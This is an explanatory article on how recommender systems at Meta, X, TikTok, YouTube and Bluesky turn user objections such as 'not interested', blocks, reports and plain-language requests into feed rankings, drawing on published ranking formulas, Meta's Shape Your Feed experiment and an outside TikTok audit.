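# Flagging ethical concerns about content: how recommender systems respond to what users object to

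## What users can flag, and what a flag says

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube use such systems to fill their feeds, based mostly on what people click, like and share and how long they watch. Users can also object to an item by tapping "not interested", hiding it, blocking its author, reporting it to the company or, since 2026, typing a sentence asking for less content like it. A flag is any deliberate objection of this kind.

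A user who flags content may have a personal objection, "I do not want to see this", or a public one, "this should not be shown to anyone". Someone tired of cookery videos has a personal objection and is satisfied once the videos stop appearing. Someone who comes across a video that encourages children to hurt themselves has a public objection, and would hardly be satisfied if the video disappeared only from their own feed. Ethical concerns are often public, but not always. A vegetarian may think eating meat is wrong and still only want an app to stop showing them pictures of steak.

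### How a feed is made

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes short descriptions of its ranking systems. One of these, *Facebook Reels AI system* (updated June 2026), describes four steps for ranking short videos ("reels"). The system first gathers candidates, such as reels from accounts the user follows and reels similar to ones the user recently interacted with. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to between 10 and 100 reels, using signals such as each reel's length and how well it matches the user's habits. Other models predict how the user would react to each remaining reel. Finally, the system combines these predictions into a ranking score for each reel, specific to that user, and puts the highest-scoring reels at the top.

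Meta names ten of the predicted reactions. Eight are about watching, clicking, liking and moving on to the next reel. The other two are about objecting, and estimate how likely the user is to ask for less content like this and how likely they are to hide the reel. So a flag can both change what the person who made it sees next and give the models an example to help predict who else would object.

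Meta lists only some of the inputs to those predictions. For the chance that someone will ask to see less, it lists the reels they recently liked, watched, shared or commented on, the reels they recently "interacted with", the match with topics they tend to watch, the authors they have watched, and the reel's author. The list doesn't name earlier flags, though "interacted with" may well include some. For Facebook's main feed, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* gives five inputs to the chance that a user will click the "X" that removes a post. All five are counts of how many posts the user has viewed over the past one to fourteen days, and none describes what the post contains.

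Behaviour supplies most of the data because there is so much more of it. A person who watches forty videos produces forty watch times and quite possibly no flags. When Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta (2022) explained that likes and interactions generate "billions of examples", and that its engineers had far fewer data points for learning what the new buttons meant. Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide to TikTok from the New Zealand online safety organisation, lists similar inputs for that app: likes, comments, shares, follows, searches, how long someone watched, whether they finished, and what other people with the same interests enjoyed.

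Researchers usually divide user signals into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit signal is something the user does to inform the system, such as giving a rating, changing a setting or flagging content. An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watch time or skipping. Meta defines explicit signals more loosely, to include likes, comments and reshares, although people normally comment to talk to somebody, and may do so in anger.

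The companies know that this arrangement leaves users with little say. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces a June 2026 statement, linked to the Threads account of Instagram head Adam Mosseri, about how following an account no longer gave users much control once recommendations took over the main feed. According to the statement, the "conversation with the system became one-sided": the system learned from what users tapped and watched, but users had no real way to tell it what they wanted.

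### The ways of objecting

The simplest way to flag content is to tap a button to see less of it, but the effect varies between apps more than the labels suggest. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, tapping "Not interested" on Instagram stops all further posts from that author, and the system will also "attempt to demote" similar content. Tapping "Hide" permanently removes only that post and makes similar ones rarer. YouTube lets users choose a reason. Its *Manage your recommendations & search results* describes a "Tell us why" step on televisions and game consoles with three answers: the user has already watched the video, does not like it, or wants no more recommendations from that channel. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *When 'For You' Isn't for You* that "Not interested" is TikTok's most effective explicit signal, though it is hard to find in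 the interface.

All of these taps affect the user's personal ranking, and the companies do not describe any of them as reaching a moderator. The companies mostly do not publish how long the effects last. Facebook says "Show less" "temporarily" lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it, but does not say for how many days. YouTube's published answers on the subject give no duration either, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. To undo feedback, a YouTube user has to delete it on a separate Google page, My Activity.

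Blocking and muting apply to accounts. According to Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings from March 2026, muting hides someone's posts while the user continues to follow them. Blocking prevents the other person from finding the user's profile, viewing their content or sending them messages. Users don't have to give a reason for either. Meta does not state whether blocking an account also reduces recommendations of similar accounts, so it is safest to assume that it affects only the blocked one. The same list includes a broader setting that turns off all suggested posts in the feed for 30 days, without identifying any post as objectionable.

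Unlike the controls described so far, a report alleges that an item breaks the platform's rules or the law, and it goes to moderation. Meta reviews the item against its Community Standards, and a user who disagrees with a decision can ask for an appeal. On Instagram and in Facebook's main feed, users can also report a post as spam or as false. Reporting is the only standard control made for public objections, since a removal takes the item out of every feed at once. But users have to state their objections in terms of the platform's rules, so a user who finds a video cruel has no grounds to report it if no rule forbids that sort of cruelty. It is also unclear whether a report does anything for the person who makes it, because Meta promises fewer similar posts to users who hide something but not to those who report it.

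Keyword and topic settings let users object to content before they see it. In Meta's example, a vegetarian adds "meat", "steak" and "carnivore diet" to a list of Hidden Words, which hides suggested posts with those words in the caption or hashtags. This is about as close as an ordinary setting comes to expressing a moral preference, but much of the preference is lost because the filter only matches words. It would hide a post headed "why I gave up meat" and let through an uncaptioned video of a barbecue.

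TikTok (2025) announced a keyword filter that also catches synonyms, and said it planned to double each user's keyword limit to 200. In an example from Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't) in your 'For You' feed*, the app might add "renovations" for a user who filters "remodeling". TikTok also has sliders for broad topics, which the company says "won't eliminate any topics entirely".

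Meta offers two settings of this broad kind, one for sensitive material such as graphic content or nudity and one for politics. Users choose how much they see of each category, as Meta defines it. All these settings affect the user's own feed and probably stay in force until the user changes them.

Platforms sometimes ask users about a post with a one-question survey. Instagram shows the options "Interested" and "Not interested" below some reels, and Facebook shows "Show more" and "Show less" below some posts. Because the company chooses when to ask, it gets answers from people who would never have looked for a button in a menu. Models then predict how users would answer for posts they weren't asked about. To predict a "Show more", Facebook uses the posts and authors for which the user chose "Show more" in the past 180 days. Meta mentions no matching record of "Show less", but it publishes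 only some of the inputs. Asking about interest is also narrow, because someone can be very interested in a video and still wish they had never seen it.

### Instructions in plain words

In 2026 Meta began letting people describe in writing what they want to see. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) introduced the first version in February, on the text-based network Threads. A user types "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. Anyone else can repost the request to apply it to their own feed, which makes Dear Algo the only control that lets one person's preference spread to other users. A person who wants to see less about miscarriage, for example, has to say so publicly.

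Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads* (2026) describes Your Algo, a private version that followed in June. Only the user sees the request, and they choose whether it lasts one, three or seven days. It began in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The short periods suit Meta's own examples, a live basketball game or a television series the user hasn't caught up on, but someone with a lasting objection to animal fighting would have to renew it every week.

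Instagram's equivalent has a similar name, Your Algorithm. Meta launched it for reels in December 2025, extended it to the rest of Instagram's recommendations in June 2026 and brought it to Facebook in October (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). According to the Mosseri statement, large language models made it possible. Ranking systems have long stored each post as an embedding, a set of coordinates that places similar posts close together. People could not read those coordinates, but a large language model can give a cluster of neighbouring posts a name, such as "men's fashion", which the user can then add or remove. On Instagram those names were topics at first, with people, moods and types of content to follow.

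Facebook's version goes further. Users can add or remove topics or write to a chatbot, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the system responds at once, in the main feed and in reels. After users tap "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may also invite them to explain "in your own words" what they liked or disliked. This is the first time Facebook users can write their own reason for an ordinary flag on an ordinary post. Meta's stated reason for confidence, in a passage that Sunil quotes, is that language models "can incorporate the interests, context, and intent behind natural language".

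### Feeds that users choose or build

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders supply the ranking. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people build a feed by combining criteria for topic, keywords, emotional tone and authorship. Users express an objection as a rule in the feed, which applies for as long as they keep that feed. The rule is separate from moderation and affects only people who subscribe to the feed.

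People find this freedom hard to use. Popowski and colleagues describe an "articulation gap", in which people ask for "funny posts" or "important news" without foreseeing the choices this leaves open, such as how much sarcasm is too much. They had 400 people describe a feed by hand. A language model then interviewed half of them about purpose, topics and awkward cases, while the other half got similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed, 29 per cent preferred their first attempt and 23 per cent were neutral. Among those who revised alone, preferences split almost evenly. So people don't fully express their views in a blank box, even when they try to, and well-chosen questions help a fair number of them. That counts somewhat in favour of Facebook's follow-up questions, if Meta asks good ones.

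MySky, a feed that runs on Bluesky, gives users sliders instead of the blank box. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University built it. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes its control panel, which follows the stages of a recommender from top to bottom. The first group of sliders sets the share of candidate posts that comes from each source, and raising one share lowers the others. In the article's screenshot, 30 per cent come from accounts the user follows, 20 per cent from posts that those accounts liked, 25 per cent from authors and topics the user has liked and 25 per cent from whatever is popular.

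A second group of sliders, labeled "Engaging", "Constructive" and "Politics", sets the ranking. The engagement score estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post, and a separate score rates how constructive the post is. The last stage limits repeated authors and topics. "Constructive" is a value control, a setting that raises or lowers content by the value it expresses, and the big platforms have nothing like it among their ordinary settings. Users can change how much the constructiveness score counts, but not the score itself, which MySky assigns. MySky has a little over 60,000 daily users.

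### One video, five objections

Suppose five people flag the same video, in which a man recommends an extreme diet. The first has seen a dozen like it and is bored. The second is recovering from an eating disorder, and the video makes recovery harder. The third, a teacher, is thinking of the teenagers who will copy it. The fourth, a dietitian, knows its claims are false. The fifth used to follow the man and now cannot stand him.

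| Who flags | Kind of objection | Control that fits best | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored viewer | Personal | "Not interested" or "Show less" | Almost nothing |
| Person in recovery | Personal | Keyword filter, or an instruction in plain words | How strict and how lasting the stop needs to be |
| Teacher | Public | Report, if a rule covers the video | The whole concern, if no rule does |
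| Dietitian | Public | Report as false, where the app has that option | The whole concern, where it has not |
| Former follower | Personal | Mute or block | Little, since the diet was never the issue |

Many of them will just tap "Not interested", and the system then receives the same information from each of the five, which is that this user tapped this button on this video. On Instagram, all five would stop seeing the man's posts and see similar ones less often. The bored viewer and the former follower get more or less what they wanted, though the former follower may miss diet videos by people he likes. The person in recovery needs something closer to a guarantee that she won't see such videos, but the system only tries to show her fewer of them. The teacher's tap removes the video from the teacher's own feed, where it could do no harm, but not from anyone else's. The dietitian can no longer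 see what the man tells his audience next.

Much of the trouble comes from deciding which videos are "similar" to a flagged one, since that depends on why the user flagged it. If the user was bored, the flag should cover the topic, and if they had a grudge against the author, it should cover the author's other videos. The teacher's flag should cover videos that make dangerous diets look attractive, but not a doctor's warning about the same diets, even though the warning may have a similar embedding because it uses the same words and pictures. Without a reason, the system relies on the kinds of similarity it can measure, and topic and author are the ones that appear repeatedly in Meta's lists.

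The teacher's flag doesn't obviously help the teenagers indirectly, either. Facebook's published inputs for ranking reels include how many other people viewed a reel and how many watched it to the end, but not how many hid it.

A flag button that doesn't ask for a reason still has advantages. Fewer people respond with each extra question, and a platform may learn more from a thousand flags without reasons than from twenty careful explanations. People would also rather keep some reasons private. For example, the person in recovery would have to tell Meta about her illness to make full use of Facebook's text box.

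No large platform lets users select a moral reason that enters their personal ranking. YouTube's three reasons do not include one, and Meta's and TikTok's settings cover only topics, words, accounts and a few fixed categories. A user can give a moral reason in a report when it matches a rule, but the report goes to moderation. Since 2026, users have also been able to type a moral reason. The teacher can tell Facebook that she wants no videos that make starvation look glamorous, or write the same thing in a Dear Algo post. It is less certain how the ranking uses her request. Meta's announcements describe asking for more or less of a topic, and a system that reduced her request to "less dieting" would also hide the doctor's warning.

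## How companies turn flags into rankings: published code and live experiments

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published code from its ranking system, and that code now includes the penalty for each kind of objection. Meta has published the design of a system that ranks posts by how well they match users' stated wishes, and the results of a live test. Facebook once tried to rank posts by whether users thought they were bad for the world, and reporters later obtained the results.

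### X's formula

X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from accounts they don't. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, a single model based on the language model Grok ranks them all. The model uses a user's history of likes, replies, shares and other interactions to estimate how likely that user is to take each of a list of actions on each post. PPC Land (2026) lists 15 actions in the January 2026 code, four of which are objections: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The others include replying, watching a video and following the author. By August the list had grown to about sixty actions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted review of the code.

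The system multiplies each estimated chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + … and so on for every action

Objections have negative weights, so a higher predicted chance of one lowers the post's score. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10, "not interested" −20 and a report −100. For one user and one post, the model estimates a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 3 per cent chance of a reply, a 1 per cent chance of "not interested" and a 0.1 per cent chance of a report. The score is 0.10 + 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.10, or 0.10. If the estimate for "not interested" rises to 4 per cent, the score falls to −0.50 and the post drops sharply, even though the estimated chance that this user would not tap the button is still 96 per cent.

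X left its real weights out of the January release. PPC Land noted that the code didn't show whether a like counted for 0.1 or 10. The May release added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run, but X released the working weights only on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. Many websites had printed exact weights before then, but those were either guesses or left over from an earlier formula that Twitter published in 2023.

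The real weights penalize objections much more heavily than the illustrative weights do. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Business Insider analysis that puts a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a follow at 4, a reply at 5 and copying the post's link at 20. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* puts a report at −234. The August figure for "not interested", −43.2, comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude.

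| Action | Estimated chance | Illustrative weight | Effect on score | X's weight, August 2026 | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 1 | +0.10 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Reply | 3% | 10 | +0.30 | 5 | +0.15 |
| "Not interested" | 1% | −20 | −0.20 | −43.2 | −0.432 |
| Report | 0.1% | −100 | −0.10 | −234 | −0.234 |
| Total | | | 0.10 | | −0.466 |

With X's weights, a 1 per cent chance of "not interested" lowers a post's score by almost as much as a certain like would raise it. Ordinary posts can score above zero only if the model usually predicts a much lower chance of an objection than in this example. If the chance of a report were 0.01 per cent, for instance, the post in the table would score above zero only if the chance of "not interested" were below about 0.4 per cent.

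X keeps changing the weights. Mick reports that "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. The effect on rankings depends on how the weights compare with each other. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so "not interested" went from offsetting 86 likes to offsetting 79. The weight of copying a link stayed at 20, so the penalty grew from 2.2 times that weight to 2.8 times. Mick's conclusion that "not interested" now "costs more" is therefore only partly right, since objections count for a bit less against posts that people like but don't share, and for more against posts that they share.

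The formula can still reward posts that upset people, despite its heavy penalty for objections. An angry reply earns a post as many points as a friendly one, and a 10 per cent chance of a reply cancels out a 1.1 per cent chance of "not interested". Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X tends to amplify posts that clash with a user's values, and the way the formula scores replies may be part of the reason.

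### Why a flag acts through a prediction

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that one particular user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has received. It is therefore wrong to say that one report cancels 468 likes, a claim that spread after the August release and came from dividing the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5). The weight for reports is large partly because reports are so rare that the model almost always estimates a tiny chance of one. With a small weight, that estimate would barely affect the ranking.

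A tap on "not interested" can enter the user's history and the model's training data, and so change later predictions for that user and, as on Facebook, for others. It doesn't directly subtract 43.2 points from a post's score. In 2023, the earlier formula also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* welcomed this because users could improve their feeds by spending some time flagging posts. That advice is reasonable as long as the model correctly learns what users object to from their flags.

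What the model learns depends on which posts it treats as alike. X says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which suggests that nobody labels a post as cruel, or as being about diets, for the ranking model to use. The model has to infer which posts belong together, mostly from how people react to them. If the people who flag one extreme diet video tend to flag others too, the model raises its estimated chance of an objection to all of those videos for anyone with a similar history. A doctor's warning about the same diets might not be affected, because different people watch it and they react differently. That would be better than matching by topic, but the model could also raise the estimate for a harmless post that has the same audience as the diet videos.

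Ranking a post lower according to each viewer's estimated chance of objecting suits personal objections but works badly for public ones, because the post drops most for the people most likely to object. A teacher who flags a diet video out of concern for teenagers mainly helps to hide it from other teachers. Teenagers who watch such videos to the end and send them to friends have a low estimated chance of objecting, so they will keep getting them.

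X's system uses actual blocks and mutes as well as predicted ones. Before scoring anything, it removes posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted and posts containing words the user has muted. A separate visibility system can drop a post after ranking or put it behind a warning. It runs 26 more checks on a post from an account the user doesn't follow than on the same post from one they do. Reports could well influence that system, or the moderators, without passing through the ranking formula.

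"Not interested" comes with no such guarantee, since the formula doesn't remove even posts with a negative total. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X converts all negative totals to a narrow range just above zero, which keeps those posts in order but below everything else. Keeping the scores positive also avoids a problem in the next steps, which multiply them. For example, X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which would raise a score of −0.4 to −0.3. A few thousand posts compete for 35 places, so a post in the bottom range will seldom appear, but it can if there is little else to show.

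X stores up to 750 scored posts for each user for three minutes. If the user refreshes within that time, X can reuse the stored scores without running the model again. This could mislead someone testing the "not interested" button, because refreshing straight after tapping it may show a ranking from before the tap.

X has also built a penalty that needs no flags, but has not switched it on. According to Mick, the penalty would take 70 per cent off the score of a stranger's post if its reposts exceeded 7 per cent of its likes, or if its link clicks were unusually high. The code's name for this pattern is "negativity". The rule would presumably catch some posts that spread through outrage, but it would also catch news of a death or a warning about a contaminated medicine, which people share without wanting to "like" them.

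In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the January code revealed little of use about how X works. The August weights partly fill that gap by showing how much a predicted objection counts against a post. But the predictions depend on users' private histories, so outsiders still can't calculate how a given flag changes a given person's feed.

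### Ranking posts against a written profile

A tap on "not interested" or "Show less" doesn't include the user's reason. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to fix this with a system that keeps a written profile of what each user wants and doesn't want. A language model compares posts with the profile.

Users start the process by writing a request on a settings page, making one to Meta's AI assistant by text or voice, or tapping a suggested reason attached to a post. A language model writes these suggestions for each post, so they might name a sub-topic or a style instead of the usual general options, such as "spam".

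A language model then adds the request to the profile, which lists the user's interests and dislikes and how strong each one is. It merges duplicates, strengthens wishes that keep coming up, deletes entries that contradict each other and links related interests. If a person wants serious reporting on a war but no footage of the dead, the model could wrongly treat those wishes as contradictory and delete them. The profile also keeps entries only for a "retention window", whose length Xu and colleagues don't give, so a lasting moral objection may expire unless the user repeats it.

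If the user asks for more of something, the system finds suitable posts and adds them to the usual candidates. Requests for less only affect posts that are already candidates.

The system then gives each post an alignment score. Ranking systems store posts as numbers and codes, so it first turns these back into words, such as the post's topic and some facts about its creator. The language model reads these descriptions alongside the user's profile and scores the whole list at once. Scores are positive for posts that match an interest and negative for posts that match a dislike.

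The language model can correctly interpret a request to avoid videos that glamorise starvation and still fail to act on it if the videos are described only as "dieting". Xu and colleagues give topics and creator details as examples of what the descriptions contain, but they don't mention a post's attitude to its subject, which is often what people object to on moral grounds.

The system then removes every post whose alignment score falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by a blend of the alignment score and the ordinary prediction of engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch and so on:

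final score = a × alignment + (1 − a) × engagement

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the user's stated wishes count. Suppose a is 0.5. A post that the user has mildly objected to (alignment −0.3) but is very likely to watch (engagement score 0.9) gets a final score of 0.30. A neutral post (alignment 0, engagement score 0.5) gets 0.25, so the unwanted post ranks higher. To reverse the order, Meta would have to set a above about 0.57, or set the threshold higher than −0.3 so that the unwanted post never reaches this step.

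The threshold is therefore the only part of the design that works like a ban, since a post that falls below it is removed however engaging it would have been. For posts above the threshold, a person's habits can still outweigh their objections, which is a problem for anyone who objects to something because they find it hard to stop watching. Meta hasn't published the threshold or the value of a.

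### Telling wanted posts from unwanted ones

The scoring model has to be fast, so Meta used a fairly small one, Llama 3 8B. Users give too little feedback to train it on that alone, so Meta had larger language models label whether posts fitted users' profiles and trained the small model on the majority labels. On a test set, these labels matched human judgments 96 per cent of the time. Meta then tuned the small model on what users had done, such as tapping "Show less", and filled the gaps with more labels from the large models.

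Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.85 per cent, but a model that always answered "no match" would have scored about 97 per cent. Their model was right about 99.4 per cent of the posts that did not match a user's wishes and 79.4 per cent of the posts that did, which implies that only about 3 in every 100 test posts were matches. Its performance on matching posts is more informative. It found roughly four in five of them, and roughly four in five of the posts it picked really did match. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, both figures were about three in four. The same model did far worse without the extra training, when fewer than half of its picks were right. Xu and colleagues do not report separately how often the model recognised something the user had asked not to see.

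The same tests included Meta's older method, which predicts how likely a user is to tap "Show less" on a post, much as X predicts "not interested". This prediction barely separated wanted posts from unwanted ones and, if anything, was slightly higher for the wanted ones. The top tenth of posts that matched the user's stated wishes had predictions of 0.208 or higher, compared with 0.199 or higher for the top tenth of posts that did not match.

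This result is evidence against formulas that rely on predicted flags, though perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. If only 3 per cent of the posts were matches, most of the others were probably about things the user had never mentioned, and there is no reason to expect people to flag those. The comparison also covers just one point in each distribution. Still, a useful prediction should be lower for posts that people have asked to see, and this one wasn't. One possible explanation is that people who follow a topic closely see many posts about it, including bad ones, and so flag more of them. A model could then learn that cookery fans often tap "Show less" on cookery videos without learning which videos they object to.

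The usual way of testing recommender systems can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a user has liked three videos out of ten and disliked two. Two systems both rank the liked videos first, but one puts the disliked videos fourth and fifth, while the other puts them last. A standard measure, the share of the top five that the user liked, is 60 per cent for both, because it treats a disliked video the same as any other video the user didn't like. A sign-aware evaluation also counts the disliked videos near the top, which gives two for the first system and none for the second.

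Adding dislikes to a model's training data can improve its score on a standard measure without ranking the disliked items any lower, because dislikes reveal what a person pays attention to, and that alone can help the model find things they will like. So a claim that a system "learns from negative feedback" means little without a count of how many disliked items it still recommends.

### The live test

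Meta tested Shape Your Feed on a random sample of adult users in the United States and Canada over several months. The comparison group had the ordinary ranking and the usual fixed feedback options. Meta let people in the test use only the suggested reasons, not type a request or speak to the assistant, so that differences in the interface would not obscure the effect of the new ranking. The results therefore don't directly measure the effect of free text, which is the part of the design best suited to an ethical concern.

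Another group got the suggested reasons but kept the ordinary feed ranking, which lets researchers separate the effect of better buttons from the effect of using people's responses to rank their feeds.

| Change compared with the ordinary system | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
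| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% (not significant) | +0.16% |

People preferred the suggested reasons, which got 76 per cent of the taps when shown alongside the fixed options with the same styling. But the new buttons alone did not measurably improve the quality of the feed. Dislikes and dismissals fell only when the system also used the answers to rerank posts. A company could easily add well-worded buttons, see people use them more and announce that it was listening to its users, without changing their feeds.

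People with the full system probably gave fewer dislikes because they saw fewer posts they disliked. They could instead have stopped bothering to complain, but that seems less likely because they used the interface more than the comparison group did, as measured by clicks.

The effect is small, however. Out of every 1,000 dislikes under the old system, about 973 remained. This is partly because the average includes the many people who never tapped a suggested reason and whose feeds hardly changed. Xu and colleagues name this as the system's main limitation. People who did tap a reason may have seen a much larger improvement, but there are no separate results for them.

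The system added only 0.043 per cent to the time taken by the critical steps in producing a feed. The published results leave out how often people visited and how long they stayed, which companies usually use to decide whether to keep a change.

### Asking what is bad for the world

Facebook did look at visits when it tested a more ambitious idea in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, by the *New York Times* reporters Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel, described the trial that November. Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and posts that reached a lot of people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and lowered those posts in the feed.

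The first version reduced the amount of objectionable material people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often, and the company tried again. The second version demoted a larger set of posts but pushed each of them down less. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first did, but the number of visits and the time people spent held steady, and Facebook approved it.

This was an unusual use of the ranking system because the survey asked people to object on the public's behalf. They could say that a post was harmful even if it broke no rule and they had enjoyed it. Their answers also affected other people's feeds, so the teacher worried about diet videos could have done more for teenagers by answering this survey than by tapping "not interested".

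The question is also vague, and people disagree about what is bad for the world, often along political lines. A model trained on the answers will reflect the opinions of whoever responds, and it may well classify a truthful report about an atrocity as bad for the world because the atrocity was. Facebook would have had to deal with these problems even if visits had not fallen.

Wider evidence suggests that companies can listen to objections and still keep their users, despite the drop in visits. In 2024 Tom Cunningham, Sana Pandey and colleagues published *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a review that grew out of a workshop with experts from industry and academia. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, the share of users who keep coming back. They also found that companies can increase retention further by adding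 other signals, including measures of quality and surveys asking people whether they want to see a particular item.

These findings are compatible with Facebook's experience if the two kinds of survey measure different things. People who say what they want to see are describing a feed they would enjoy, so a company that provides it can expect them to return. But when asked what is bad for the world, they may condemn posts that they and others like to read. Removing those posts could make the feed better for society but less attractive to its users. If so, companies have a much stronger commercial reason to act on personal objections than on public ones. This is a guess based on a single trial and a general review, and nobody seems to have published a test comparing the two questions.

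The length of an experiment could also affect its result. People may visit less for weeks after a company removes material that attracted them, but be more likely to still use the app a year later. A short trial would detect only the drop in visits.

The review also found that few people use the controls, but that the choices they make with them agree fairly well with surveys and measures of quality. This fits the results of Shape Your Feed, where a limited number of people gave useful information through the buttons.

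### The limits of a company's own tests

Only the company can randomly assign its users to different rankings. If dislikes fall only in the group that gets a new ranking, that ranking is almost certainly the cause. An outsider who sees a feed change after a flag can't easily rule out that it would have changed anyway.

Meta's results count a dislike from someone bored with a topic the same way as a dislike from someone horrified by a video. The 2.74 per cent fall could therefore come entirely from people seeing fewer dull posts. To find out whether the system respects ethical objections, Meta would have to ask people for their reasons and compare the results for each. It could do this fairly easily, since it already collects some of that information through its suggested reasons.

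Surveys can measure things that taps don't, but they also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that changes to a ranking can affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment. Effects on broader attitudes, such as satisfaction or wellbeing, are seldom large enough for an ordinary experiment to detect, so a company that finds no change in wellbeing may have had too few people in its test.

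Tests on a sample of users also miss what happens when a change reaches everyone. The makers of cruel pranks won't notice if a small fraction of users stop seeing their videos, but if every user does, they may give up or learn to make pranks that the system doesn't recognise. For a public objection, the makers' response matters more than the effect on any one feed, and a test that compares two groups of viewers over the same few months can't measure it.

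Companies decide which tests to publish. Meta's engineers presented a favourable result for Shape Your Feed at a conference. The "bad for the world" trial, in which acting on what users said reduced visits, became public because reporters saw an internal summary.

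## What outside audits found

Outside researchers can test a company's flag buttons with a test-account audit, in which scripts run accounts with identical histories, flag videos on some of them and compare the resulting feeds. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University ran one on TikTok and found that "Not interested" sharply reduces how often a topic appears while someone keeps using the button, but that the topic can return if they start watching it again. Findings from two older studies of YouTube conflict on whether a similar button has much effect. European law has begun to set standards for such controls, but the auditors hired by the platforms have hardly measured whether the controls work.

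### TikTok accounts with the same past

TikTok's feed depends on what an account has watched and is partly random, so a fair comparison needs accounts with the same history. To copy an account, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the data that the app sends to TikTok as the account watches and skips videos, changed it so that it seemed to come from a new account, and sent it again. This gave the new account the same history without playing any videos. To check the method, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and looked at the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each. The copies and the original had similar shares of cooking videos, far higher than those of three fresh accounts.

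The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Cooking videos are common and mostly harmless. Fitness videos can promote unrealistic bodies, and betting videos are rare but risky for people prone to gambling. A language model labelled each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and creator's profile. Its labels matched those of human raters about 95 per cent of the time, but it missed around a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real shares of cooking videos were probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

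The researchers did five runs for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), and each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5 per cent of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5 per cent for accounts that skipped everything. The equivalent figures were 38 and 1.5 per cent for fitness, and 44.5 and 1.5 per cent for sports betting.

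In the second phase, the researchers used copies of these accounts to signal a loss of interest. Two copies skipped every video, and two others marked each video on the topic as "not interested". The second pair watched each video before flagging it, so the flag had to outweigh the interest they had signaled by watching.

Skipping content and marking it "not interested" both reduced the topic's share of the feed. In a separate test on cooking, with two accounts for each behaviour, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed if the accounts kept watching it, 16 per cent if they skipped it and 4.75 per cent if they marked it "not interested". Skipping therefore cut the topic by almost half, and flagging cut it by 84 per cent, to a level that Kaplan and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from a feed with no personalisation. The advantage of flagging was less reliable in the fifteen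 main runs, where it clearly beat skipping in ten and did not differ significantly from it in the other five.

In the third phase, one account in each pair carried on as before. The other stopped objecting and went back to watching videos on the topic in full. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the second account got significantly more of the topic than the first.

| Topic | Runs in which flagging clearly beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
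|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

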